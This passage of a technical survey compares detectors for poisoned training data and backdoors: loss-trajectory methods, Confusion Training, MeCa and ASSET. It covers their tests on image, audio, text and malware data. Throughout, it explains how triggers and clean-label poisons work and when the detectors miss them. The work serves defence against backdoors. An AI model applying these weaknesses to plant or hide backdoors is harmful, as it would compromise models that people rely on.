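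The poison ratio in these tests was 20%, which is very high. At 1%, the lowest ratio in the study, the ASR for LWS was 26.3% on SST-2 and 29.6% on QNLI, still far below the 83.9% and 95.1% without a defence. The seeds make up 1% of the training data, so at that ratio there are as many seeds as poisoned samples. At lower ratios, some seeds must be clean. If 0.1% of QNLI's 100,000 training samples were poisoned, at least 900 of the 1,000 seeds would be clean. SEEP also flags at least 1% of a clean dataset, although clean accuracy dropped by at most half a percentage point when He and colleagues ran it on clean data.

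SEEP still relies on the early-loss assumption, since it uses the samples that are easiest to fit as seeds for its search. A partial backdoor or a slow clean-label attack could cause it to pick the wrong seeds. He et al. did not test a partial backdoor.

### The loss after convergence

Telltale, the detector that Gao and colleagues developed, relies on their observation that poisoned and clean trajectories differ more clearly after the model has converged, meaning that further training hardly changes its performance. Telltale works in four steps:

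1. It trains a model in the ordinary way and records every sample's loss. When the loss on held-out validation data levels off, training continues for a set number of epochs, and Telltale keeps only the losses from this last stretch.
2. An LSTM encoder, a neural network designed for sequences, turns each shortened trajectory into a short list of numbers $z_0, \dots, z_{n-1}$. It learns to do this together with a decoder, which Telltale discards afterwards.
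3. A Fourier transform converts the list into frequency components,
$$F_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} z_j\, e^{-2\pi i jk/n},$$
and Telltale keeps both the size (amplitude) and the angle (phase) of each component.
4. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups points that lie in dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers.

DBSCAN suits the task because the defender doesn't have to set the number of clusters. Clean data should form one cluster, while poisoned samples should form a second one or appear as outliers. Gao and colleagues also tried k-means and hierarchical clustering. Both found at least 97% of the poison in a poisoned dataset, but on clean data they wrongly flagged 51.0% and 42.8% of the samples, because they were set to always split the data into two clusters.

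With BadNets on CIFAR-10, Telltale used epochs 93 to 120. BaDLoss instead uses the first 30 epochs of a 100-epoch schedule. Gao and colleagues found that including the early epochs made detection worse. With the full trajectory, the TPR fell from 99.9% to 90.2% for BadNets, from 97.3% to 89.0% for a partial backdoor and from 96% to 84% for Narcissus, while the FPR rose to between 2.1% and 4.3%.

Each of the main tests used a single attack. These are some of the results:

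| Data | Backdoor | Poison ratio | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA (trigger differs by image) | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Partial | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0% | – | 1.24% |
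| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Partial | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Mini-Speech Commands (audio) | Universal | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | Universal | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Universal | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| TREC (short questions) | Universal | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age estimation from faces | Universal | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The last row is a regression task, in which the model predicts a person's age instead of a class. Methods that look for outliers within each class can't handle this directly, but loss trajectories can be recorded for any task with a loss. The test is small, with about 41 poisoned images among 4,113.

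Some of Telltale's results fall outside the limits given in its abstract, which says that it detected at least 95.52% of poisoned samples with an FPR of at most 0.61% in all evaluations. The TPR was lower on AudioMNIST and TREC, and the FPR was higher on ImageNet and on clean CIFAR-10. A test against an attack that tries to blend in with clean data fell outside both limits. None of these misses is large, and the body of the paper reports them.

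On clean CIFAR-10, Telltale's false positive rate of 1.24% means about 620 false alarms. On the dataset poisoned with Narcissus, it flagged 24 of the 25 poisoned images and about 305 clean ones, roughly 330 in total. It flagged fewer images in the poisoned dataset than in the clean one, so a defender can't tell from the number of flagged samples whether an attack took place.

Gao and colleagues examined Telltale's mistakes on two attacks, WaNet and ISSBA. Telltale missed 67 poisoned images with WaNet and 14 with ISSBA, and in both cases the backdoored model failed to assign about 60% of the missed images to the attacker's class. Those images may have contributed little to the backdoor. The model also misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged, so Telltale seems to flag hard or unusual samples as well as poisoned ones.

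### Which steps do the work

Gao and colleagues removed parts of Telltale in a test on CIFAR-10 with a universal backdoor and a poison ratio of 1%. Without the encoder, the TPR fell to 85.2% and the FPR rose to 35.3%. Without the Fourier transform, the figures were 83.3% and 40.1%. Removing both left Telltale clustering the raw losses after convergence, which gave a TPR of 68.5% and an FPR of 47.1%, not far from flagging samples at random.

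The reason the two steps help so much is less clear. Gao and colleagues argue that a loss trajectory is like a signal over time, and that such signals are often easier to tell apart by their frequencies. However, Telltale applies the transform to the encoder's output, whose values needn't follow the order of the epochs.

A Fourier transform also adds no information. It multiplies every distance between points by the same factor, $\sqrt{n}$. Only the conversion to amplitude and phase changes which points are relatively close. DBSCAN is sensitive to that factor because it counts neighbours within a fixed radius, which Gao and colleagues set to 5. If they kept this radius when they removed steps, some of the drop in performance may have occurred because the radius no longer suited the data. Repeating the test with the best radius for each version would show whether it did.

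### What each method needs

| | BaDLoss | SEEP | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted clean data | 250 samples | None | None |
| Main settings | Share to reject (40%) | Share of seeds (1%), neighbours (5), stopping density | Convergence threshold, clustering radius (5), minimum neighbours (4) |
| Training before detection | 30% of a normal run | Full fine-tuning run (3 epochs) | Full run (30 to 400 epochs) |
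| Share of a clean dataset flagged | 40% | At least 1% | 1.24% on CIFAR-10 |
| Lowest poison ratio for a single attack | 0.05% | 1% | 0.05% |

The trajectories take very little storage. Alex and colleagues needed 72 megabytes for 1.2 million ImageNet images over 15 epochs. The main burden is the extra training run, which is shorter for BaDLoss because it stops early. Telltale's run can be long. For Narcissus, it took 400 epochs, of which the method used the last 23.

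BaDLoss is the only one of the three methods that needs trusted data, yet it discards far more clean samples than the others usually do. This is partly because it removes a fixed 40% of the data, whether the poison ratio is 10%, 0.05% or zero. SEEP and Telltale adjust the number of samples they flag to the data, but their settings still have to suit the dataset. He and colleagues chose SEEP's number of neighbours and stopping density in a preliminary study of one simple attack on SST-2, and SEEP's FPR was much higher on AG News.

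Telltale's published accuracy is clearly the highest, but its developers did not compare it with BaDLoss or SEEP or test it against several attacks at once. DBSCAN can in principle find more than one poisoned cluster, but the clusters may not stay separate, because Alex and colleagues found that simultaneous attacks make the loss less stable.

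## How does training on mislabelled clean data expose poisoned samples?

Training on mislabelled clean data stops a model from learning what each class looks like, but the model can still learn that a trigger goes with a label. If the model can still predict a sample's label after this training, the sample is probably poisoned. Qi and colleagues based their detector, Confusion Training (CT), on this idea.

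Spectral Signatures, BaDLoss, SEEP and Telltale are passive detectors because they rely on poisoned samples behaving differently in an ordinary training run. The attacker can design the poison with that run in mind, but has no control over what the defender does with the data. An active defender therefore chooses a training procedure that separates clean samples from poisoned ones, even if the resulting model is useless as a classifier.

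Qi and colleagues also state the difference formally. A detector consists of a measurement $\phi$, such as a sample's loss, and a rule $\xi$ that decides from the measurement whether to flag the sample. A passive defender trains a model on the suspect dataset $\tilde{D}$ with the ordinary procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and looks for the best rule within a false positive budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\xi}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{\theta} = \mathcal{A}(\tilde{D})$$

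An active defender chooses the training procedure $\mathcal{A}^*$ as well:

$$\max_{\xi,\, \mathcal{A}^*}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\phi, \theta^*, \xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(\phi, \theta^*, \xi) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \theta^* = \mathcal{A}^*(\tilde{D})$$

The best active detector can't be worse than the best passive one, because ordinary training is one of the procedures the defender can choose. This is true by definition and gives no help in finding a better procedure, particularly as a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't measure the TPR. (ABL lies somewhere in between. It changes the training loss, but only to widen a gap that it expects to find anyway.)

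### How Confusion Training works

CT starts from a model trained normally on the suspect data, which has therefore learned the backdoor along with the classes. It then trains this model for another 6,000 steps. Each step combines a batch of suspect samples, with their labels unchanged, and a batch of trusted clean samples with random wrong labels:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CT}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{mislabelled}}}{\lambda}$$

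Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the mislabelled batch has 95% of the weight. CT then flags the suspect samples whose labels in the dataset match the model's predictions.

CT gives the trusted images new random wrong labels at every step. If the labels stayed fixed, the network would memorise both them and the suspect dataset, so CT would flag everything. CT also excludes each trusted image's true label from the random draw, which makes the model worse than chance on clean data and so reduces false positives. The defender doesn't have to label the trusted images for this, because the normally trained model's predictions are accurate enough to use instead.

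In the suspect dataset, the plane with the grey pixel is labelled "bird", and so is an ordinary photograph of a bird. During CT, the trusted set also contains photographs of birds, but they are labelled "truck" at one step, "frog" at the next, and never "bird".

The model can predict the ordinary bird's label only from the image's content. With 95% of the weight spread over nine wrong labels and 5% on the right one, the loss is lowest when the model gives "bird" a probability of about 5% and every other class about 10.6%. This makes "bird" the least likely label, and the image's loss is about 3.0. The prediction doesn't match the label, so CT doesn't flag the image.

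The plane image has the grey pixel, which never appears in the trusted set. Nothing contradicts the link between the pixel and "bird", so the model can keep that link and predict "bird" with a probability close to 1. The prediction matches the label, so CT flags the image.

### Six rounds

In practice, one round doesn't separate the samples cleanly enough, so CT runs six. After each round except the last, it ranks the whole suspect dataset by loss and keeps the samples with the lowest loss. It keeps 1/2 of the dataset after the first round, then 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100, which for CIFAR-10 is 25,000, 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 images. The next round trains a new model on the kept samples before repeating the confusion step.

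If 150 of the 50,000 images are poisoned and CT keeps all of them, their share rises from 0.3% in the first round to 30% in the last. The model can then learn the backdoor more easily and has fewer clean images from which to learn the classes. Because CT ranks the full dataset in each round, a poisoned image that drops out in one round can come back in a later one.

Finally, CT narrows the search to suspicious classes. For each class, it fits a single Gaussian distribution to all the learned representations and then a pair, with one fitted to the samples whose labels match the model's predictions and the other to the rest. CT treats the class as a possible target and flags the matching samples only if the pair fits much better.

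The extra rounds take fairly little time because the later training sets are small. On one graphics card, CT took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 minutes for Spectral Signatures.

### What the tests found

Qi and colleagues tested CT on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks, mostly at a poison ratio of 0.3%, which is low for this literature. With 2,000 trusted images, CT caught an average of at least 96.0% of the poisoned samples for every attack and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining on the cleaned data, the attack success rate was at most 3.7%. On traffic signs, CT caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned samples for each of nine attacks.

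These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, together with the results for a base set of only 250 images:

| Backdoor | Poison ratio | TPR, 2,000 trusted | FPR, 2,000 trusted | TPR, 250 trusted | FPR, 250 trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 96.2% | 15.8% |
| WaNet | 5% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
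| CL (clean-label) | 0.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 13.7% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 2% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 2.0% |
| TaCT (partial) | 0.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 16.8% |
| None | 0% | – | 2.2% | – | 12.5% |

The TaCT result is the most impressive. Low early loss is known to be a weak clue for partial backdoors, and in the same tests ABL left TaCT with an ASR of 99.0%. CT only requires that the model learn the poison, even if it does so slowly.

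A small base set mainly causes CT to discard more clean data. With 250 trusted images, the model sees too little of the clean distribution to become confused about all of it, so it still predicts many clean labels correctly, and CT flags those images. Models trained on the remaining data still had clean accuracy above 91% in every case. As with Telltale, the number of flagged samples doesn't indicate whether there was an attack. Even with 2,000 trusted images, CT flagged about 1,100 images in a clean dataset, compared with about 650 under BadNets.

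CT did even better on the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 5,000 trusted ones. Against three attacks at a poison ratio of 1%, it had a TPR of at least 99.5% and an FPR of 0.1%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the FPR was low because the dataset's size and difficulty make clean samples harder to memorise. They cleaned the data with a network of 11 million parameters, then used it to train a network of 150 million parameters, which reached about 80.7% accuracy with an ASR of zero. CT also worked on non-image data. In 600,000 feature vectors from program files, used to train malware detectors, it found at least 99.8% of the poison with an FPR of 3%.

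CT's reliability depends heavily on the choice of network. Qi and colleagues got stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but CT often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, even after they tuned the settings for each. Their explanation is that CT needs a network that is easy to train.

CT can also fail when the defender trains only part of a network. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a pre-trained image encoder and trained only the classification layers on top of it, as a user with little computing power might. CT found none of the BadNets or Blend samples, although 20% of the target class was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large share of clean samples that still had a minimal loss after confusion training. On its own, that should make CT flag too many samples, not miss all the poisoned ones. The cause may be CT's check for suspicious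 classes, which clears a whole class if its samples don't form two distinct groups.

### When the trigger looks like the class

CT assumes that a model can still learn the backdoor after losing the link between content and label. *BaDExpert* (2023) provides independent evidence that a model can easily lose this link while keeping the backdoor. In its experiments with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, making backdoored models unlearn clean samples at a low enough learning rate cut clean accuracy by about 50% while the ASR hardly changed, whether the defender had one clean sample or 2,000.

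The assumption can still hold when poisoned samples are correctly labelled. Suppose a clean-label attacker adds the grey pixel to a photograph of a bird and leaves the label as "bird". Training on the mislabelled birds in the trusted set makes the model less likely to predict "bird", but the pixel can still trigger that prediction because no trusted image has it. This is consistent with the TPR of 100% for both clean-label attacks in the table.

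CT can miss poisoned images when the trigger resembles features that the network associates with birds. Trusted photographs of birds contain similar features, and CT pairs them with wrong labels thousands of times. The model then stops associating both the trigger and the ordinary bird features with the bird label, so the poisoned image becomes as hard to fit as any other bird image. Pan and colleagues give this as the reason CT missed all 25 Narcissus images in their tests.

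The mathematical argument for CT doesn't cover entangled triggers. Qi and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear classifier with two classes, CT reaches a TPR of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and an FPR of at most $\varepsilon$ for an exponentially small $\varepsilon$. But the proof assumes that the trigger has its own input coordinates, separate from those that distinguish the classes.

Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, though. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested CT on Narcissus with 500 poisoned images instead of 25, and CT cut the ASR from 91.2% to 9.9%. Activation Clustering, which had also missed all 25 images in Pan and colleagues' tests, cut it to 4.3%. This suggests that Narcissus is hard to detect partly because it needs so little poison.

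Han and colleagues also tested three clean-label attacks from the Wicked Oddities family, which use the triggers of BadNets, Blend and SIG. The ASR after cleaning was still between 57% and 81%, even though CT finds nearly all the poison with these triggers in Qi and colleagues' tests. The failure probably has a cause other than the triggers looking like the target class.

### Unlearning instead of mislabelling

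CT needs clean data from outside the suspect dataset. *Mellivora Capensis* (MeCa; Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) picks clean samples from the suspect dataset itself and makes the model unlearn them, rather than training it on them with wrong labels. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) also uses unlearning, to reveal a backdoor in an already trained model, but it needs about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images.

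MeCa chooses the samples by how sensitive they are to interference. It replaces a randomly placed patch of each image $x$ with a perturbation designed to raise the loss, and compares the model's output before and after:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(\hat{x})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = (1 - \hat{m})\,x + \hat{m}\,\delta$$

Here $\hat{m}$ marks the patch, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ. When Pu and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets or Blend, the output for most poisoned images barely changed, presumably because the trigger almost entirely determines the prediction. But many clean images were just as stable, so the score alone can't separate the two groups. It can only identify some images that are very likely to be clean.

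The full method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and score every sample.
2. Treat the most sensitive samples as clean, and raise the model's loss on them so that it unlearns them. Train on the rest, score everything again, and repeat with a larger clean group each time. Clean accuracy falls over the rounds while the ASR rises.
3. Treat every sample that the resulting model misclassifies as clean and the others as poisoned. Train a new model on the clean ones.
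4. Optionally, give the suspected samples the labels that the new model predicts, and use them for further training.

MeCa does the reverse of ABL by unlearning samples that are probably clean and leaving the backdoor in place. Its weak point is the early selection of these samples, because unlearning poisoned ones by mistake starts to remove the backdoor that the method depends on.

Pu and colleagues offer a proof that poisoned samples resist perturbation, but it applies only as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Their tests used poison ratios between 5% and 20%, well below that limit but far above the 0.3% used in most of the CT tests.

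Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning ratio, MeCa cut the average attack success rate from 74.5% to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.3%. With relabelling, accuracy rose to 86.7%. On a clean dataset, the method lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The drop was much larger on Imagenette, which has only 9,469 training images. Average accuracy over five attacks there fell from 94.1% to 70.2%.

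All five of those attacks had an ASR of 0.00% on Imagenette, which is odd for a model that misclassifies 30% of clean test images. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the ten classes, it would assign about 3% of triggered images to the attacker's class by accident. MeCa may have also discarded many clean images of that class, so that the new model rarely predicted it. Checking this would require the TPR and FPR, but Pu and colleagues report only ASR and accuracy.

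## How does ASSET separate poisoned samples from clean ones?

ASSET trains a model by alternating between lowering a loss on trusted clean samples and raising a loss on the suspect data. These steps roughly cancel for clean samples in the suspect data, because those samples resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss keeps rising. After training, the defender flags the samples with an unusually high loss.

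Pan and colleagues wanted a detector that also works on unlabelled data, such as the large image collections that developers use for pre-training. Confusion Training can't do this because it relies on wrong labels.

### Two steps that cancel

In its simplest form, the method looks for parameters

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} \mathcal{L}_{\min}\big(f(x \mid \theta)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathcal{L}_{\max}\big(f(x \mid \theta)\big)$$

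where $D_b$ is the base set and $D_s$ is the whole suspect dataset, including any poison. The model $f$ is the detector, which the defender throws away afterwards. The two losses can be the same or different, as long as lowering one counteracts raising the other on clean data.

Pan and colleagues found that training on both terms at once was unstable, so ASSET alternates between them. It takes a gradient descent step on a batch from the base set, then a gradient ascent step on a batch from the suspect dataset, and repeats. (Gradient ascent is descent with the sign reversed, so the loss goes up.)

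A short calculation shows what is left after the two steps. Suppose both use the same loss and the same step size $\alpha$, and let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the average gradients on clean and poisoned samples. At a poison ratio of $\varepsilon$, a pair of steps changes the parameters by about

$$-\alpha\, g_c + \alpha\big[(1-\varepsilon)\, g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p\big] = \alpha\,\varepsilon\,(g_p - g_c).$$

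Nearly all of the clean gradient disappears. The remaining gradient tends to raise the loss on poisoned samples and slightly lower it on clean ones, as the defender wants. This is only a sketch, since it ignores random differences between batches and any change in the gradient between the two steps. But it shows that ASSET has a weaker effect when fewer samples are poisoned, because the remaining gradient is proportional to the poison ratio. It is a hundred times weaker at 0.05% than at 5%.

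### Flat and uneven outputs

Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. ASSET's basic loss is the variance of these logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(x \mid \theta)_i - \bar{f}(x \mid \theta)\big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $\bar{f}$ is the mean of the logits. With three classes, the logits (0, 0, 0) all equal their mean, so the variance is 0. The logits (3, 0, 0) have a mean of 1 and differ from it by 2, −1 and −1, so the variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.

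The formula contains no label. Descent on the base set trains the detector to give clean images flat outputs, with all logits about equal. Ascent on the suspect set pushes the outputs to be uneven. The outputs for clean suspect images stay fairly flat because both kinds of training affect them, while those for poisoned images become uneven.

When the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues use cross-entropy for the ascent step instead, because it reaches good detection sooner. The two losses measure different things, as three possible outputs for an image from the first class show:

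| Logits | Probability of the first class | Variance | Cross-entropy for the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 33% | 0 | 1.10 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 91% | 2 | 0.10 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | 2% | 2 | 3.72 |

Raising the variance can lead to either of the last two rows. Raising the cross-entropy leads only to the last one, where the model gives the sample's label a very low probability. For the plane with the grey pixel and the label "bird", the ascent step trains the detector to classify the image as not a bird.

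The two steps still oppose each other on clean data. An output that gives all $k$ classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\log k$ whatever the label, or about 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Ascent pushes a clean image's loss above this value, and descent on the variance pulls it back.

ASSET uses the variance loss on the base set even if the defender has labels for it. Pan and colleagues found that this detects more poison than using cross-entropy. They suggest that training can lower the variance loss more steadily because it doesn't depend on the class. The cross-entropy gradient changes a lot from batch to batch, since a small random batch may contain many images of one class and none of another.

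### Where a single offset fails

Pan and colleagues identify two situations in which the alternating steps don't separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The first is a low poison ratio. The ascent step responds to the average loss over a batch, which a few poisoned samples hardly affect.

The other is an attack that the model learns slowly, such as Narcissus. The detector then needs long training, during which a large network can memorise individual images. It then has a low loss on every image in the base set and a high loss on every image in the suspect set, whether clean or poisoned.

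The objective favours this memorisation. Both the variance and the cross-entropy can grow without limit, so a network that can tell the base images from all the suspect images can lower the objective without limit. The method therefore works only if training separates out the poison before the network memorises the rest. Pan and colleagues do not prove that the alternating steps converge, and they leave open how many samples the method needs and why some pairs of losses work better than others.

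In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the single offset became much less accurate as the poison ratio fell. At a ratio of 20%, it had a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 0.83%. At 5%, which is still a high ratio, the TPR was 39.0% and the FPR 37.3%, about the same as flagging samples at random.

### An inner loop that concentrates the poison

The remedy starts from an ideal case in which the defender already knows which samples are poisoned. The ascent step could then use only those samples, so it would push strongly on them at any poison ratio. Memorisation would do no harm, because only poisoned samples would end up with a high loss.

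A defender doesn't know this, but a mostly poisoned subset would give much of the same benefit. In the calculation above, $\varepsilon$ becomes the share of poison among the samples in the ascent step. If half of them are poisoned, the push is ten times as strong as with a random batch at a poison ratio of 5%, and a thousand times as strong as at 0.05%.

ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks the most suspicious samples from each suspect batch. The inner loop uses a second, backdoored model, which the defender has trained on the suspect data in the ordinary way. A small network $M$ takes this model's logits for an image and produces a number between 0 and 1. ASSET trains $M$ to give 0 for the base batch $B_b$ and 1 for the suspect batch $B_s$:

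$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{x \in B_b} \ell\big(M(x), 0\big) + \frac{1}{|B_s|}\sum_{x \in B_s} \ell\big(M(x), 1\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters of $M$, $M(x)$ is short for its output on the logits of image $x$, and $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, the two-class version of the usual loss:

$$\ell(m, t) = -t\log m - (1-t)\log(1-m)$$

The two training targets again offset each other on clean images. Clean images in the two batches have similar logits, so $M$ is trained to output both 0 and 1 for much the same input, and the best compromise is about 0.5. If the backdoored model gives poisoned images logits that never occur in the base set, $M$ has no conflicting target of 0 for them and can output a value close to 1.

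The inner network has to be small, or it would memorise the batches as the detector does. It has two layers with 128 hidden units, or about 1,500 parameters for ten classes, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet18.

$M$ takes only the backdoored model's logits as input, not the image, so it can't distinguish the plane with the grey pixel from a real bird if that model gives both the same logits. ASSET is therefore an active method that still relies partly on traces in a finished model, a reliance that Qi and colleagues had criticised in earlier detectors. Pan and colleagues accept that these traces are imperfect, but argue that the inner loop doesn't have to find every poisoned sample, only raise the share of poison in the ascent step. This seems right, but if the inner loop does no better than chance, ASSET is back to a single offset.

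Many batches contain no poisoned images. For example, with 25 poisoned images in 50,000 and batches of 128, about 94% of batches would contain none, so any image the inner loop picked from them would be clean. The published algorithm has no special rule for such batches. Presumably the errors do little damage because they fall on different clean images each time, and the descent steps partly undo them.

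In the BadNets test at a 5% poison ratio, adding the inner loop raised the TPR from 39.0% to 99.5% and cut the FPR from 37.3% to 5.24%. The paper elsewhere gives an FPR of 0.55% for what seems to be the same test, so the 5.24% may be a misprint or come from a different run. At a 20% poison ratio, the inner loop raised the TPR to 99.9% and cut the FPR to 0.03%.

The paper contains two errors that could mislead anyone implementing the method. Its printed definition of binary cross-entropy has a plus sign before the second term instead of a minus, so minimising the loss would push $M$ towards 1 on the base set rather than 0. The text also describes the inner loop as taking a descent step for the base batch and then an ascent step "to minimize" the loss on the suspect batch. Ascent would increase that loss, pushing $M$ towards 0 on both batches. The pseudocode correctly uses descent for both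 steps.

### The full procedure

With both loops in place, ASSET works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Draw one batch from the base set and one from the suspect dataset.
3. Update the detector with a descent step that lowers the logit variance on the base batch.
4. Train $M$ on the first model's logits for the two batches, and keep only the suspect samples whose score from $M$ is unusual.
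5. Update the detector with an ascent step that raises the loss on the samples from step 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
7. Compute the detector's loss on every suspect sample and flag those above a threshold.

Steps 4 and 7 need different kinds of cut-off. In step 4, missing some poison is better than letting many clean samples through, because clean samples weaken the separation. In step 7, the defender wants to catch as much poison as possible without too many false alarms.

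### The cut-off inside each batch

A fixed number of suspects per batch wouldn't suit step 4, because the amount of poison varies from batch to batch. ASSET uses Adjusted Outlyingness, a measure from robust statistics. It compares a value's distance from the median with the normal spread of the data on the same side of the median. For a value $x$ above the median,

$$\mathrm{AO}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{med}}{w_{+} - \mathrm{med}}$$

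and a similar formula applies below it. As *Finding Outliers in Surface Data and Video* (2016) explains, $w_{+}$ is the end of the upper "whisker" in an adjusted boxplot, meaning the largest value in the data that is still inside a boundary called the fence. *RobPy* (2024), which presents a software package for robust statistics, gives the upper fence for data with a longer tail on the right as

$$Q_3 + 1.5\, e^{3\,MC}\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

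where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles. $MC$, the medcouple, measures how lopsided the data is, and is zero for symmetric data. The fence is then the same as in an ordinary boxplot.

ASSET keeps the samples with an outlyingness of at least 2. The score that corresponds to this limit depends on the batch. Suppose the scores from $M$ in one batch have a median of 0.50 and quartiles of 0.48 and 0.52, and the whisker reaches the fence. If the scores are symmetric, the fence is at 0.58 and the cut-off is 0.66, twice as far from the median. If the scores have a longer upper tail, with a medcouple of 0.2, the fence moves to about 0.63 and the cut-off to about 0.76.

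Outlyingness is also high for values far below the median, which here would be images that look especially clean. The pseudocode keeps everything above the limit without specifying a side of the median, but the text makes clear that ASSET is meant to select the samples most likely to be poisoned.

The rule should also stop working when more than about a quarter of a batch is poisoned. The upper quartile then falls among the poisoned samples, which moves the fence out beyond them, so hardly any count as outliers. Yet Pan and colleagues report that ASSET missed only four poisoned images in a BadNets test where half the data was poisoned. They don't explain how the inner loop found outliers in that case.

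### The final cut-off

Pan and colleagues found that an obvious method for step 7 fails when there is little poison. That method fits two Gaussian curves to the losses, one for the clean samples and one for the poisoned ones. The clean losses often have more than one peak, so both curves end up fitting clean samples and neither fits the few poisoned ones.

ASSET fits a single Gaussian to the half of the samples with the lowest losses, then flags every sample whose loss is so high that the fitted density there is below $10^{-6}$. The method assumes that at most half the data is poisoned, so if the detector has worked and the poisoned samples have the highest losses, the lower half contains only clean samples. Unlike Spectral Signatures, ASSET doesn't require the defender to estimate the poison ratio.

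Because the cut-off is set at a density of $10^{-6}$ rather than a probability, its distance from the mean in standard deviations depends on how spread out the losses are. It is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean when the standard deviation is 1, and about 5.9 when it is 0.01. Pan and colleagues say that the cut-off keeps samples with a probability above 99.99% as long as the variance is below 10. This holds for the fitted curve but not necessarily for the clean samples, because the curve describes only the lower half of the losses.

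The difference matters most when nearly all the data is clean. If the clean losses follow a normal distribution, the lower half has a lower mean and about 60% of the full spread. The cut-off falls 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of all the clean losses, so ASSET would wrongly flag 0.3% to 1.2% of the clean samples, or about 140 to 590 in a dataset of 50,000. With more poison, the lower half covers more of the clean samples, so false alarms should become rarer.

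Even this is optimistic for a dataset with no poison, where Gao and colleagues measured an FPR of 37%. The ascent step is a more likely cause than the cut-off rule, which can't account for so many false alarms alone. Even without poison, the inner loop picks the most unusual samples in each batch, and if it keeps picking similar clean images, the detector learns to give them a high loss.

### What the defender needs

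ASSET needs the suspect dataset, a model trained on it, and a base set. On CIFAR-10, training this model took 1,800 seconds on one graphics card and the detection steps took another 1,800, compared with 6,300 seconds for Confusion Training on the same kind of card. For unlabelled data, the defender also has to choose the detector's number of logits, since the number of classes may be unknown. Pan and colleagues tried values from 5 to 1,000, and ASSET caught more than 90% of the poison from the attack they tested each time.

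The base set is the hardest of these to obtain. In most of the tests, Pan and colleagues drew its 1,000 unlabelled images at random from the dataset's official test set. This is close to ideal, because the test images are unpoisoned and come from the same source as the training images.

The size of the base set mattered little. Against BadNets at a 5% poison ratio, ASSET had a TPR of 98.2% with ten trusted images and 99.5% with 1,000 or 5,000. However, the ten images were one from each class, so choosing them required knowing their labels.

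The source of the base-set images matters more. Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 with base sets from other collections. The TPR was 98.6% with images from CIFAR-100 and 87.3% with images from STL-10. With traffic signs, ASSET flagged all the clean images and none of the poisoned ones. This makes sense because CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles have no counterpart in a collection of traffic signs, so nothing cancels the ascent step for them.

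Pan and colleagues conclude that some mismatch is acceptable if it doesn't drastically change the task, but their results don't quite fit this. CIFAR-100 made a better base set than STL-10, even though it has no classes in common with CIFAR-10 and STL-10 has nine of its ten. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same larger pool of tiny images, so collecting and resizing images in a similar way may matter more than having similar content.

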